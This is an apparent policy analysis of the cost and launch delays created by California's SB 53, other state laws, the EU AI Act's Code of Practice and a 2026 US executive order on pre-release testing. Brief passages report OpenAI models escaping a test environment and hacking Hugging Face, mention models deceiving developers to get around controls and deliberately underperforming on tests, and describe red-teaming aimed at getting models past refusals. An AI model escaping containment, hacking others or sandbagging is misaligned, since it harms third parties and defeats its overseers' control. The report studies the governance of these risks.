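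California went through a similar change earlier. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before starting to train a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down fully. The bill would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Both requirements could have caused delays that a count of staff hours would miss. A California Assembly committee also proposed outside audits from 2028 and a new state body to update the definition of covered models.

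The public argument over SB 1047 was more about scope than about hours or dollars. Newsom objected that the bill would hold large AI systems to strict rules even when they did simple tasks, according to the Kiowa County Press, and that smaller models could be equally dangerous. Critics summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought its threshold might come to cover routine development while missing small models with worrying abilities. The bill had no revenue test, so it could also have reached a young company with one expensive model and few customers. At Rinehart's highest estimate and $1,000 an hour, compliance would have cost such a company 2.8% of a $100 million training budget.

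California's fiscal analyses don't fill the gap, because the legislature's appropriations committees estimate what a bill will cost state agencies, not companies. The state does require a full economic assessment of major regulations, which is the source of the $100.61 wage, but SB 53 is a statute and did not need one. An official estimate of what SB 53 costs OpenAI or Anthropic would require a special study.

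### California's first year

SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, provides the only direct experience of these laws. Nobody outside the state government can yet count the reports developers have filed, because the law exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests and the Office of Emergency Services will publish its first anonymised totals in 2027 at the earliest. The frameworks and transparency reports are public, and at least one revision closely followed the state laws. OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework, designed to match the requirements of all three states, on the day in May that the Illinois House passed SB 315.

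The 2026 model delays that developers have explained had causes other than the state laws. The US government restricted two models in June, and OpenAI's pauses from August followed its own safety concerns. Anthropic, meanwhile, launched new models at least nine times between February and early November. SB 53 may have delayed some of those launches by a day or two, but regular delays of weeks would be hard to reconcile with that schedule.

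The duty to publish risk assessments doesn't seem to have delayed OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI released the model without publishing assessments it had committed to publish, including on the loss of control over a model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the disputed claim eleven days after the launch. If the group is right, OpenAI released Astra without waiting for the documents, and if it is wrong, OpenAI had met the requirement in time.

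SB 53's incident-reporting requirement may be narrower than its drafters hoped. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law did not cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. Most of the law's categories of critical incident require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

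This narrow definition partly explains why the first-year burden looks small. If developers rarely have an incident that counts, they rarely spend staff time on reports. A broader definition would take more staff time, and OpenAI has asked for a stronger law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company had opposed SB 53 before it passed. The change suggests that OpenAI didn't find the existing duties unbearable. But it came just after an embarrassing incident, and a large company can gain from rules that its smaller rivals would find harder to meet.

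State enforcement has so far concentrated on that incident. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September and mentioned broader monitoring of AI companies' compliance with state law. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November for allegedly creating a public nuisance and engaging in unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026).

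The suit could cost OpenAI far more than an SB 53 fine. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and take the profits from practices he considers risky. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Older, more general laws carry these larger consequences, so the cost of SB 53 alone understates the legal risk a developer may face in California.

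SB 53 could still become more burdensome without any change to its text. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, lists decisions that California has yet to settle, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. A framework of 20 general pages and one with a measurable test for every threshold would both cover the law's ten subjects, but the second would take much longer to write and would restrict the company more.

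Opposition to the laws has softened as their requirements have shrunk. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Sixteen months earlier, AEI had published Rinehart's attack on the RAISE bill. Bailey and Rinehart were judging different laws, and Bailey's approval of published safety commitments doesn't necessarily extend to audits or to the emergency shutdown powers that Newsom proposed on 18 November (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*).

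### Overlapping rules and smaller developers

Critics argue that the state laws are costly because there are so many of them. In *Why State AI Laws Are Piling Up* (2026), a podcast from the law firm Goodwin, partner Gabe Maldoff said that state legislators had proposed thousands of AI bills over the past few years. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter, complained that a company should not need 50 legal opinions to release one product. A developer could write one excellent framework and still pay lawyers to check it against every state's wording.

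Most of those thousands of bills have little to do with frontier models. Many, like Colorado's 2024 law, concern the use of AI in hiring, lending or housing, and they bind the bank or employer as well as the company that supplies the software. The state laws that overlap on frontier model safety are mainly the three described here. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* also mentions a narrower Connecticut law on internal reporting and whistleblowers. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have introduced bills as well.

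The three laws are also very similar. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with differences in scope and reporting times. In the extreme case where a developer had to do all the work three times, at Rinehart's highest estimate and $1,000 an hour, it would cost about $8.4 million, or 1.7% of revenue at the $500 million line. OpenAI uses a single framework for all three states, which suggests that the real multiple is much closer to one than to three.

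The three laws differ mainly in their incident deadlines, the agencies that receive the reports, and Illinois's audit and disclosure statement. A company can handle most of these differences with a checklist. A federal law could remove some of them, because all three states accept certain federal standards in place of their own if the two are substantially equivalent, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. California does this only for incident reporting, and Congress has not yet passed a law that would qualify.

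Smaller developers have a stronger complaint in principle, because much of the cost is fixed. A company with $600 million in revenue must write the same kind of framework, run the same employee channel and, in Illinois, pay for the same kind of audit as a company with more than a hundred times its sales. Auditors' prices for this work aren't known yet. A generous upper guess is $5 million, the sum Alexander assumed for METR's entire yearly budget. An audit at that price would cost a developer at the revenue threshold 1% of its revenue, and Anthropic a negligible share.

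The thresholds keep most small companies out of this range. Only a handful of models had passed 10^26 operations by mid-2026, though the European Union's threshold for general-purpose models is ten times lower. SB 53 also appears to exempt a small company that only adapts someone else's frontier model, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. A well-funded laboratory that crosses that threshold with little revenue must produce the short report but faces no SB 53 fines.

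That protection may weaken as computing gets cheaper. Mondaq cites projections of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, though the number of developers would grow more slowly. The $500 million revenue cutoff would still exempt new companies from the heavier duties if lawmakers keep it. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, so that companies can tell before training a model whether the law will apply to them.

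The laws will affect small companies that only buy access to frontier models mostly through their contracts. National Law Review expects new clauses on incident reporting and more questions from corporate buyers. Tam advises businesses to review their agreements with AI developers for safety and reporting duties. A start-up building on Claude or GPT-6 Astra might spend a few hours with a lawyer on this.

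## What does the EU AI Act cost the makers of general-purpose models?

The EU's AI Act is stricter than the three state laws because developers of the most capable models must test them for severe risks and judge those risks acceptable before release. A 2023 estimate put the cost of complying at roughly €0.8 million to €1.4 million per model, a tiny fraction of the cost of building one. No official has to approve a model before launch, so any delay is most likely to come from testing. The Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests.

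### Two tiers of duty

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The Act calls the company that puts the model on the EU market its provider. The European Commission explains that every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes these tasks in more detail. The documentation covers the model's design, training data, intended uses and energy use. Providers keep it for ten years and have 14 days to answer requests from companies that build on the model. Their web crawlers, which collect text from websites, must not bypass paywalls and must respect publishers' signals refusing collection. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose a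 systemic risk.

A provider can prepare nearly all of this during training, because it knows its data and design long before launch. A missing document also doesn't seem to stop a launch. In August 2026, a year after the duty began for new models, more than 30 AI companies had not published their training summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some may have had only older models, which have until August 2027 to comply, but any that had launched a newer model did so without the summary.

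The heavier tier covers models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced abilities. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, test the models, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face these extra duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 training operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold and to give companies a quick way to contest it.

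### The safety chapter step by step

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Meta refused and has to show compliance in other ways.

The developer starts with a safety framework, much like the one California requires. In it, the developer defines measurable levels of danger, including at least one that its models have not reached, and the safeguards required at each level. The developer must also estimate when a future model will pass the highest level reached so far.

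For each new model, the developer then lists the risks, which always include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer gathers outside information on each risk, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

The developer then compares the results with the levels in its framework, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests. If a risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It also has to protect the model from theft. At a minimum, it must plan for an outside attack by roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

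Finally, the developer explains its decision in a model report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The report includes test results, at least five random samples from each relevant test, and plans for developing the model over the following six months.

After launch, the developer monitors the model and reports serious incidents. It has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. As with the state laws, these reports don't delay a release.

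### What must happen before a launch

The table applies the deadlines to an imaginary launch on Thursday 1 October 2026, ignoring public holidays.

| Step | Deadline | Date in the example | Could it hold up the launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Two weeks after passing 10^25 operations, or after learning that the model will | During training | No |
| Confirm the safety framework | Four weeks after notifying, and two weeks before launch | 17 September at the latest | For a newcomer |
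| Test the model | Before launch; at least 20 business days is usually appropriate | Start by 3 September | Yes, if testing starts late |
| Judge the risks acceptable | Before launch | By 1 October | Yes, with no upper limit |
| Submit the model report | By launch, or up to 15 business days later | 1 October, or 22 October with an interim report | Rarely |
| Update the report | Every six months for the most capable models | By 1 April 2027 | No |

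The Code sets no deadline of its own for notifying the Commission but refers to Article 52 of the Act, which, as adopted in 2024, gives the two weeks shown in the table. A model that uses 10^26 operations passes the 10^25 threshold after a tenth of its training. If training took 100 days at a steady pace, the developer would pass the threshold on day 10, have to notify the Commission by day 24 and need a framework by day 52 at the latest. Both deadlines would fall long before the model was ready to sell.

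The framework deadline matters mainly to a company training its first model of this size, particularly if the model passes the threshold near the end of training. The company could have a finished model and still need to write a framework, confirm it and wait two weeks. An established developer already has a framework and mostly has to keep it current, so the waiting period should not delay a launch unless the developer rewrites the framework just beforehand.

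The 20 business days (four weeks) are an example of adequate time, not a required wait. They cover designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests, and a developer can do much of that before training ends. Testing delays a launch only if it finishes after the other preparations. If sales and engineering need only two weeks and no testing can start before training ends, four weeks of testing delay the launch by two weeks.

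Independent outside evaluators must also test the model and have adequate time to do so. They can work alongside the company's own testers, but a developer that starts looking for evaluators only when training ends could be delayed much longer. Samwald and colleagues give a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. With 20 business days of testing after that, the process would take eight weeks. A developer that still finds nobody qualified can go ahead, as long as it allows for the added uncertainty when it judges the risks.

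Only the decision on whether the risks are acceptable is open-ended. A developer that finds its model too dangerous must add safeguards and assess it again, however long that takes. As in California, the company writes the standard it has to meet. A company that sets a lenient standard will rarely have to wait, although it must justify its criteria to the AI Office.

The developer can deliver the full model report up to 15 business days after launch if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, which makes the report less likely to delay the launch. The developer must still provide an interim report without delay, explaining why the risks are acceptable and whether the model changes the wider picture of risk.

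Frequent releases could make the process more burdensome. A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier safety case must finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change, though it can reuse the parts of the old assessment that still hold. The developer can also skip the outside evaluation of a new model if the model scores no higher than an earlier safe model on relevant tests and has no other feature that raises the risk. A cheaper version of an existing model may qualify, but a more capable one usually won't.

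In principle, the rules could delay training and internal use as well as release. Signatories to the Code promise to continue developing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable, and "use" includes the developer's own use.

It is unclear how far the law supports such a gate. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules would not apply during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. If that position holds, the Act adds little development delay beyond what a signatory imposes on itself, as long as the model stays contained.

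### What The Future Society estimated

The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, published its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* in December 2023, as negotiators were settling the final text. It estimated that complying with Article 28b, the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model. The group chose this draft as the one it considered strictest among those under discussion.

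The table lists its figures, with euro totals calculated from its assumptions. The first total is slightly more than 1.34% because of rounding.

| Training operations | Total investment | Internal tests | Outside tests | Documents and quality system | Total compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €60.7 million | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | 1.34% |
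| 10^25 | €234.5 million | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 | €456.5 million | €508,000 | €161,000 | €360,000 | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1.99 billion | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The group assumed that internal tests of a model trained with 10^24 operations would take five extra staff three months of full-time work. Two were researchers paid €424,906 a year, the highest advertised salary it found at Anthropic, and three were legal or operations staff paid €200,000. It also assumed that each tenfold increase in training compute would add a third to the time.

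Outside evaluators would charge $3,000 a day for ten days a month, plus a flat fee of €30,000, and the developer would assign one and a half staff to help them. The work would take one month for most models and three for the largest. The estimate also includes a second evaluation for models that fail the first, with the chance of failure rising from 10% at 10^24 operations to 90% at 10^26.

Compliance takes up a smaller share of investment in larger models because the cost of building a model grows much faster than the cost of compliance. Between the smallest and largest models in the table, investment rises about 33-fold and compliance cost only 1.7-fold. Chips and other hardware account for nearly all of the increase in investment, while the compliance documents cost the same for models of every size.

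The Future Society made several assumptions that raised its estimate, such as San Francisco salaries and a testing team on top of the developer's existing one. But it was arguing for stricter rules than the negotiators were considering, so it had reason to want a small percentage. Two of its other choices lowered the percentage.

The group compared the cost of compliance with the full purchase price of the hardware, although a developer can use the same chips for several models. If only a fifth of the hardware cost were attributed to GPT-4, the compliance share would rise from 0.22% to about 0.8%. The group defended its choice by arguing that frontier developers often have to buy their own chips, so the capital needed is the real constraint.

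The €360,000 for documents and quality management, which makes up 44% of the estimated cost for the smallest model, is less reliable. It comes from the Commission's 2021 estimate for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, which fall under different rules. The Future Society argued that the lighter duties in Article 28b would offset the greater complexity of a general-purpose model, but that is a guess.

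### What has changed since 2023

The final Act and the Code replaced Article 28b, and the estimate leaves out much of what they require. It has no separate figure for securing a model against theft, monitoring it after launch, reporting incidents or running a copyright policy. Security could be the most expensive of these, though a developer with a valuable model would pay for much of it anyway. The Act also applies the risk duties only to models with systemic risk, so most models at 10^24 operations now avoid the costs that produced the 1.34%.

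A one-off calculation also understates the cost because developers release models repeatedly. At The Future Society's cost for a model trained with 10^26 operations, a full assessment for each of Anthropic's nine launches up to early November 2026 would come to about €12.7 million, roughly 0.1% of what Anthropic was spending in a year on training, research and internal use. Even if the missing items and higher salaries made the true cost ten times higher, the share would be a little over 1%.

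*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's third draft with what leading companies had already promised or were doing. Where the two match, a company's added compliance cost is close to zero. However, the law firm Latham & Watkins warns in its *EU AI Act* that the Code's detailed guidelines on compliance and audits may clash with the way a company already works. Changing who is responsible for a decision can take more effort than writing a document, and The Future Society's method would miss some of that effort.

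### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office can also demand technical documents and corrective steps, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can appoint independent experts and seek access to a model's source code, according to its *Article 92* page.

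These fines are far larger than California's. The limit depends on the previous year's turnover, so Anthropic's was about $138 million in 2026, or about 18 hours of its third-quarter sales. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 alone would raise the limit for 2027 to about $1 billion. The threat of a fine that size could make a company postpone a launch when its tests are incomplete.

The AI Office sent its first formal questions in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The companies without training summaries received separate questions on copyright and data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. Mätzler, whose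 firm represents providers in the EU, described the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

The Commission's tone hardened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 11 September a spokesman publicly raised the possibility of recalling models, the strongest measure the Act allows (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more detailed questions about how many incidents had happened, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe.

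ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had been reporting incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Punto Informatico called the Commission's requests an investigation, but Virkkunen described them as a first step that formal investigations could follow. Hardwareluxx noted that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the requests as questions on 24 November.

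None of these requests kept a model off the market. Answering them takes lawyers and engineers away from other work, but a company can keep selling and training models while it does so. The requests might still delay a launch if a company becomes more cautious because it knows officials are watching, but outsiders could not easily measure that.

The AI Office also has a small safety staff. Pisonero Hernández, of the news service Agence Europe, reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Code's chairs had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone. If officials had to approve each model, that shortage could create a queue. Under the current rules, a developer submits its report and launches, so a slow review doesn't delay the release.

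### Mistral and the American giants

Mistral, the French developer, competes with companies that have far more money. Without figures from Mistral, this comparison uses a hypothetical European company that has revenue of €300 million a year and releases one model trained with 10^25 operations in that time. The Future Society's figure of €981,000 would be 0.33% of that revenue. Nine assessments of larger models would have cost Anthropic about 0.04% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If the estimates are ten times too low, the European company would pay over 3% of its revenue and Anthropic about 0.4%.

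The maximum fine is also harsher on smaller companies. The €15 million limit equals 3% of turnover for a company with €500 million in turnover, and the share rises as turnover falls. For the imaginary company, it would be 5%. The Commission can impose a smaller fine, but a company deciding whether to launch has to consider the worst case.

Experience gives the large American companies a further advantage. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe" only by comparing it with a model it knows in detail, usually one of its own. A company that has assessed many models has more to compare against. Newcomers are also the most likely to have a finished model already when they face the two-week framework deadline.

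Small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones that the EU calls small mid-caps, can submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside testing. But a company that can afford a €234 million model may be too large to qualify. METR (2025) has released a free sample framework based on the Code, which should save a newcomer some drafting.

A developer behind the frontier does not have to follow the Code's security commitment for a model less capable than one anyone can already download. If it trains a model with fewer than 10^25 operations, it will normally face only the documentation and copyright duties, and free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty. Europe's smaller developers therefore face the full set of duties only when they try to catch up with the leaders.

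A European company also finds it harder to avoid the rules. An American developer can launch at home and bring a model to Europe later, but if Mistral delayed its European launch, it would give up its home market during the wait. Mistral does save a little because it doesn't need to appoint a representative in the EU, as a foreign provider must.

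## How long does testing before release take?

The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as adequate for most tests. Developers have taken both far more and far less time. OpenAI launched GPT-4 about seven months after it finished training, while some outside testers of its o3 model reportedly had less than a week in 2025. A US executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before a release. Testing overlaps with other work, so none of these figures is in itself a release delay.

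### What testers check, and when

Developers usually start testing during training, on saved copies of the model called checkpoints. Staff ask a checkpoint about dangerous subjects, such as making pathogens, and set it practical tasks, such as breaking into a practice network. A model that fails with a clumsy prompt may succeed with better instructions and tools, so testers spend time on elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on elicitation and, under chemical and biological risks, another on whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed.

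Red-teaming, the attempt to make a model misbehave, depends more on the finished product because attackers try to talk the model out of its refusals or get past the filters that screen its conversations, which developers tend to add late. Microsoft AI's staff attacked MAI-Thinking-1 throughout its development, but a developer still has to repeat at least some attacks on the version it plans to sell, because further training can create new weaknesses.

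Outside testers usually start work near the end of a model's development. METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete without help, and the security company Irregular runs hacking evaluations for developers such as Meta. CAISI and its British counterpart, the government-backed AI Security Institute (AISI), focus on security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

If tests show that a half-trained model can already find serious software flaws, staff can start building protections long before launch. Early testing also leaves less to do after training. If a developer needs 40 days of testing and can do 30 of them on checkpoints, the versions of the model saved during training, only ten days remain after training ends. Those days delay the launch only if everything else is ready before testing finishes.

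### From seven months to a few days

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it on 14 March 2023. It said at the time that it had spent six months making the model safer and better aligned. Staff were improving GPT-4 as well as testing it during those months, so testing alone would have taken less time.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI gave staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models, while earlier testers had months. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said automated tests had made its evaluations faster. The newspaper also reported that testers often evaluated checkpoints instead of the released model, and OpenAI said the two were basically identical.

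METR reported having longer to test o3, with about three weeks of access before the launch, but it cautioned that it had still done the evaluation in a relatively short time and with simple tools. Both accounts can be right, since OpenAI did not have to give every tester the same amount of time.

Developers' own statements suggest that testing before release takes weeks for 2026 models. Anthropic's staff had at least five weeks with some version of Claude Mythos Preview before the company published its system card in April. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI had spent 700,000 GPU hours attacking its GPT-5.6 Sol system to find weaknesses, and that people would continue the tests for two more weeks before launch. A GPU hour is one graphics processor working for an hour.

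That total would take about 29 days on 1,000 chips, or three days on 10,000. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, it would cost $2.1 million, about a twelfth of the $25 million that Scott Alexander guessed for a year's compliance. A rich developer can therefore run a great many automated attacks in a few days. The two weeks of human testing are harder to shorten and were more likely to delay the launch. They apparently overlapped with the limited preview that OpenAI had agreed to at the government's request, in which case the total wait was shorter than the two combined.

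The 700,000 hours measure the effort spent on testing, but the delay also depends on what the tests find. In OpenAI's hacking tests, the model found the beginnings of attacks on Firefox and Chrome but didn't complete a working one, and OpenAI judged it to be below its critical level for cyber ability. If the model had reached that level, it would have needed stronger safeguards, with no fixed limit on the time needed to build them.

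### What CAISI's agreements provide

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with it since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the new agreements let government evaluators test models before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators see what a model could do for someone who got past them.

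The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI lacks permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A developer can launch without CAISI's approval, so any delay comes from the developer's choice to wait for the findings or to fix something the evaluators discover.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month if most of them took place after the 2024 agreements. The total includes models already on the market, so it can't be used to work out how many launches the testing could have affected. It also doesn't measure how long each test took.

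### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build two things. One was a classified set of tests of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework with three parts:

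- A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as covered.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
- It can work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order also states that nothing in this section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for AI models.

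The 30 days cover only the time before the limited preview. The order sets no limit on how long the preview lasts, so ordinary customers could wait longer than 30 days. If the government used all 30 days and the partners then had the model to themselves for two weeks, the public would get it 44 days after the review began. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to plan for the access period and warn customers that new models may arrive later.

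An earlier draft of the order would have allowed a much longer wait, of up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. Trump rejected that draft in May, hours before he was due to sign it. Some industry officials had wanted a limit of 14 days. The typical lead on Epoch AI's capabilities index is seven weeks, so a 90-day wait would last longer than the lead, while a 14-day wait would take up less than a third of it.

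Developers have reasons to take part even without a legal duty. Levi and colleagues expect that companies that stay out may have a harder time winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, said the industry generally fears that a voluntary system will later become mandatory. The order's disclaimer gives developers limited reassurance, since in the same month the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.

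### The framework nobody can read

Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that officials finished the framework on schedule, by 1 August. They briefed companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on the meetings, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. It excludes open models, including those that anyone can download. Several officials, rather than a single agency, carry out the review.

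Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Reviewers then examine something close to the real product, but delay is more likely because companies have less other work left to do while the test runs. The government can test an earlier checkpoint while training continues.

Axios also reported that employees would have limited access to a model during the 30 days, and that the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean that a company's own staff would lose some or all use of their newest model. If so, the framework restricts internal use as well as release. Researchers would have to use an older model for up to a month, which could slow work on the next one.

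The wording could also mean that the limits apply mainly to people handling the copy under review, since the order requires protection against insider risk when developers give the government access. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, and only the text could settle the point. The amount of delay depends heavily on which reading is right, because only the stricter one would slow research.

The framework may add less than 30 days even to a participant's schedule. Semafor reported that it would likely mirror evaluations already under way. The large developers had agreements with CAISI before August, so the new review delays them only to the extent that it lasts longer or starts later than the old one would have.

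### How officials have applied it since August

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September, 28 days after the White House briefing, so either the review took less than the full 30 days or testing had begun before the briefing under the CAISI agreement. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that US organisations had tested Mythos 5.1 before its launch but AISI had not. It was the first time Anthropic had left out the British institute. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out two days after Mythos 5.1.

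On 22 September Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until a US review. A senior official told Politico that this was the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Neither company confirmed the request.

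If that is the policy, the two governments have to test one after the other. A 30-day American review followed by two weeks of testing in Britain would take 44 days, compared with 30 if they ran at the same time. In September the companies launched on the planned day rather than wait longer, and the British institute didn't get to test before release. The policy apparently reduced testing without delaying the launch.

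Google's Gemini 4 Argon is the clearest case of a developer using a staged process like the one in the order. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, which covered the 30 September announcement, reported that Google voluntarily gave the US government early access, released the model only to vetted cybersecurity experts, and planned to collect their feedback before a wider release. But Google attributed its caution to the model's abilities, and Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in much the same way before the order existed, so the government's involvement could account for only a small part of Argon's delay.

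None of these accounts gives the start or end date of a government review, so outsiders can't calculate how long one took. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed its unsettled points, including which models it covers and whether it prevents sharing with foreign governments. The 30 days remain a maximum, and no public case shows a developer reaching it.

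### What makes testing add days

Evaluators are scarce. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each released nine models a year, as many as Anthropic had released in 2026 by early November, 30-day reviews of every model would take 810 days in total. That would require more than two teams working without a break, each reviewing one model at a time. Two launches in the same week would need two teams at once. Even fewer people can work on classified tests, which require staff with security clearances both at the developer and in government.

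Giving outside testers late access has the same effect as slow testing. If they need ten working days but receive the model a week before launch, the developer, which controls access, must either delay the release or accept less testing. The developer can avoid this by sharing a checkpoint earlier, but the testers then have to determine how much the model changed afterwards.

A failed test adds the time for a fix and a retest. If an evaluation takes ten days, a fix seven and a retest another ten, the total is 27 days instead of ten. The Future Society assumed that 90% of the largest models would fail their first outside evaluation, which would make the average about 25 days with these durations. A critic of testing might count the 15 extra days as delay caused by the rule, while a supporter would answer that testing is meant to find failures and get them fixed.

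Developers face the same testing again when they update a model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it. A company that releases a point version every few weeks could not give each one a new month-long review without the reviews overlapping. The EU Code eases this problem by allowing developers to reuse earlier results.

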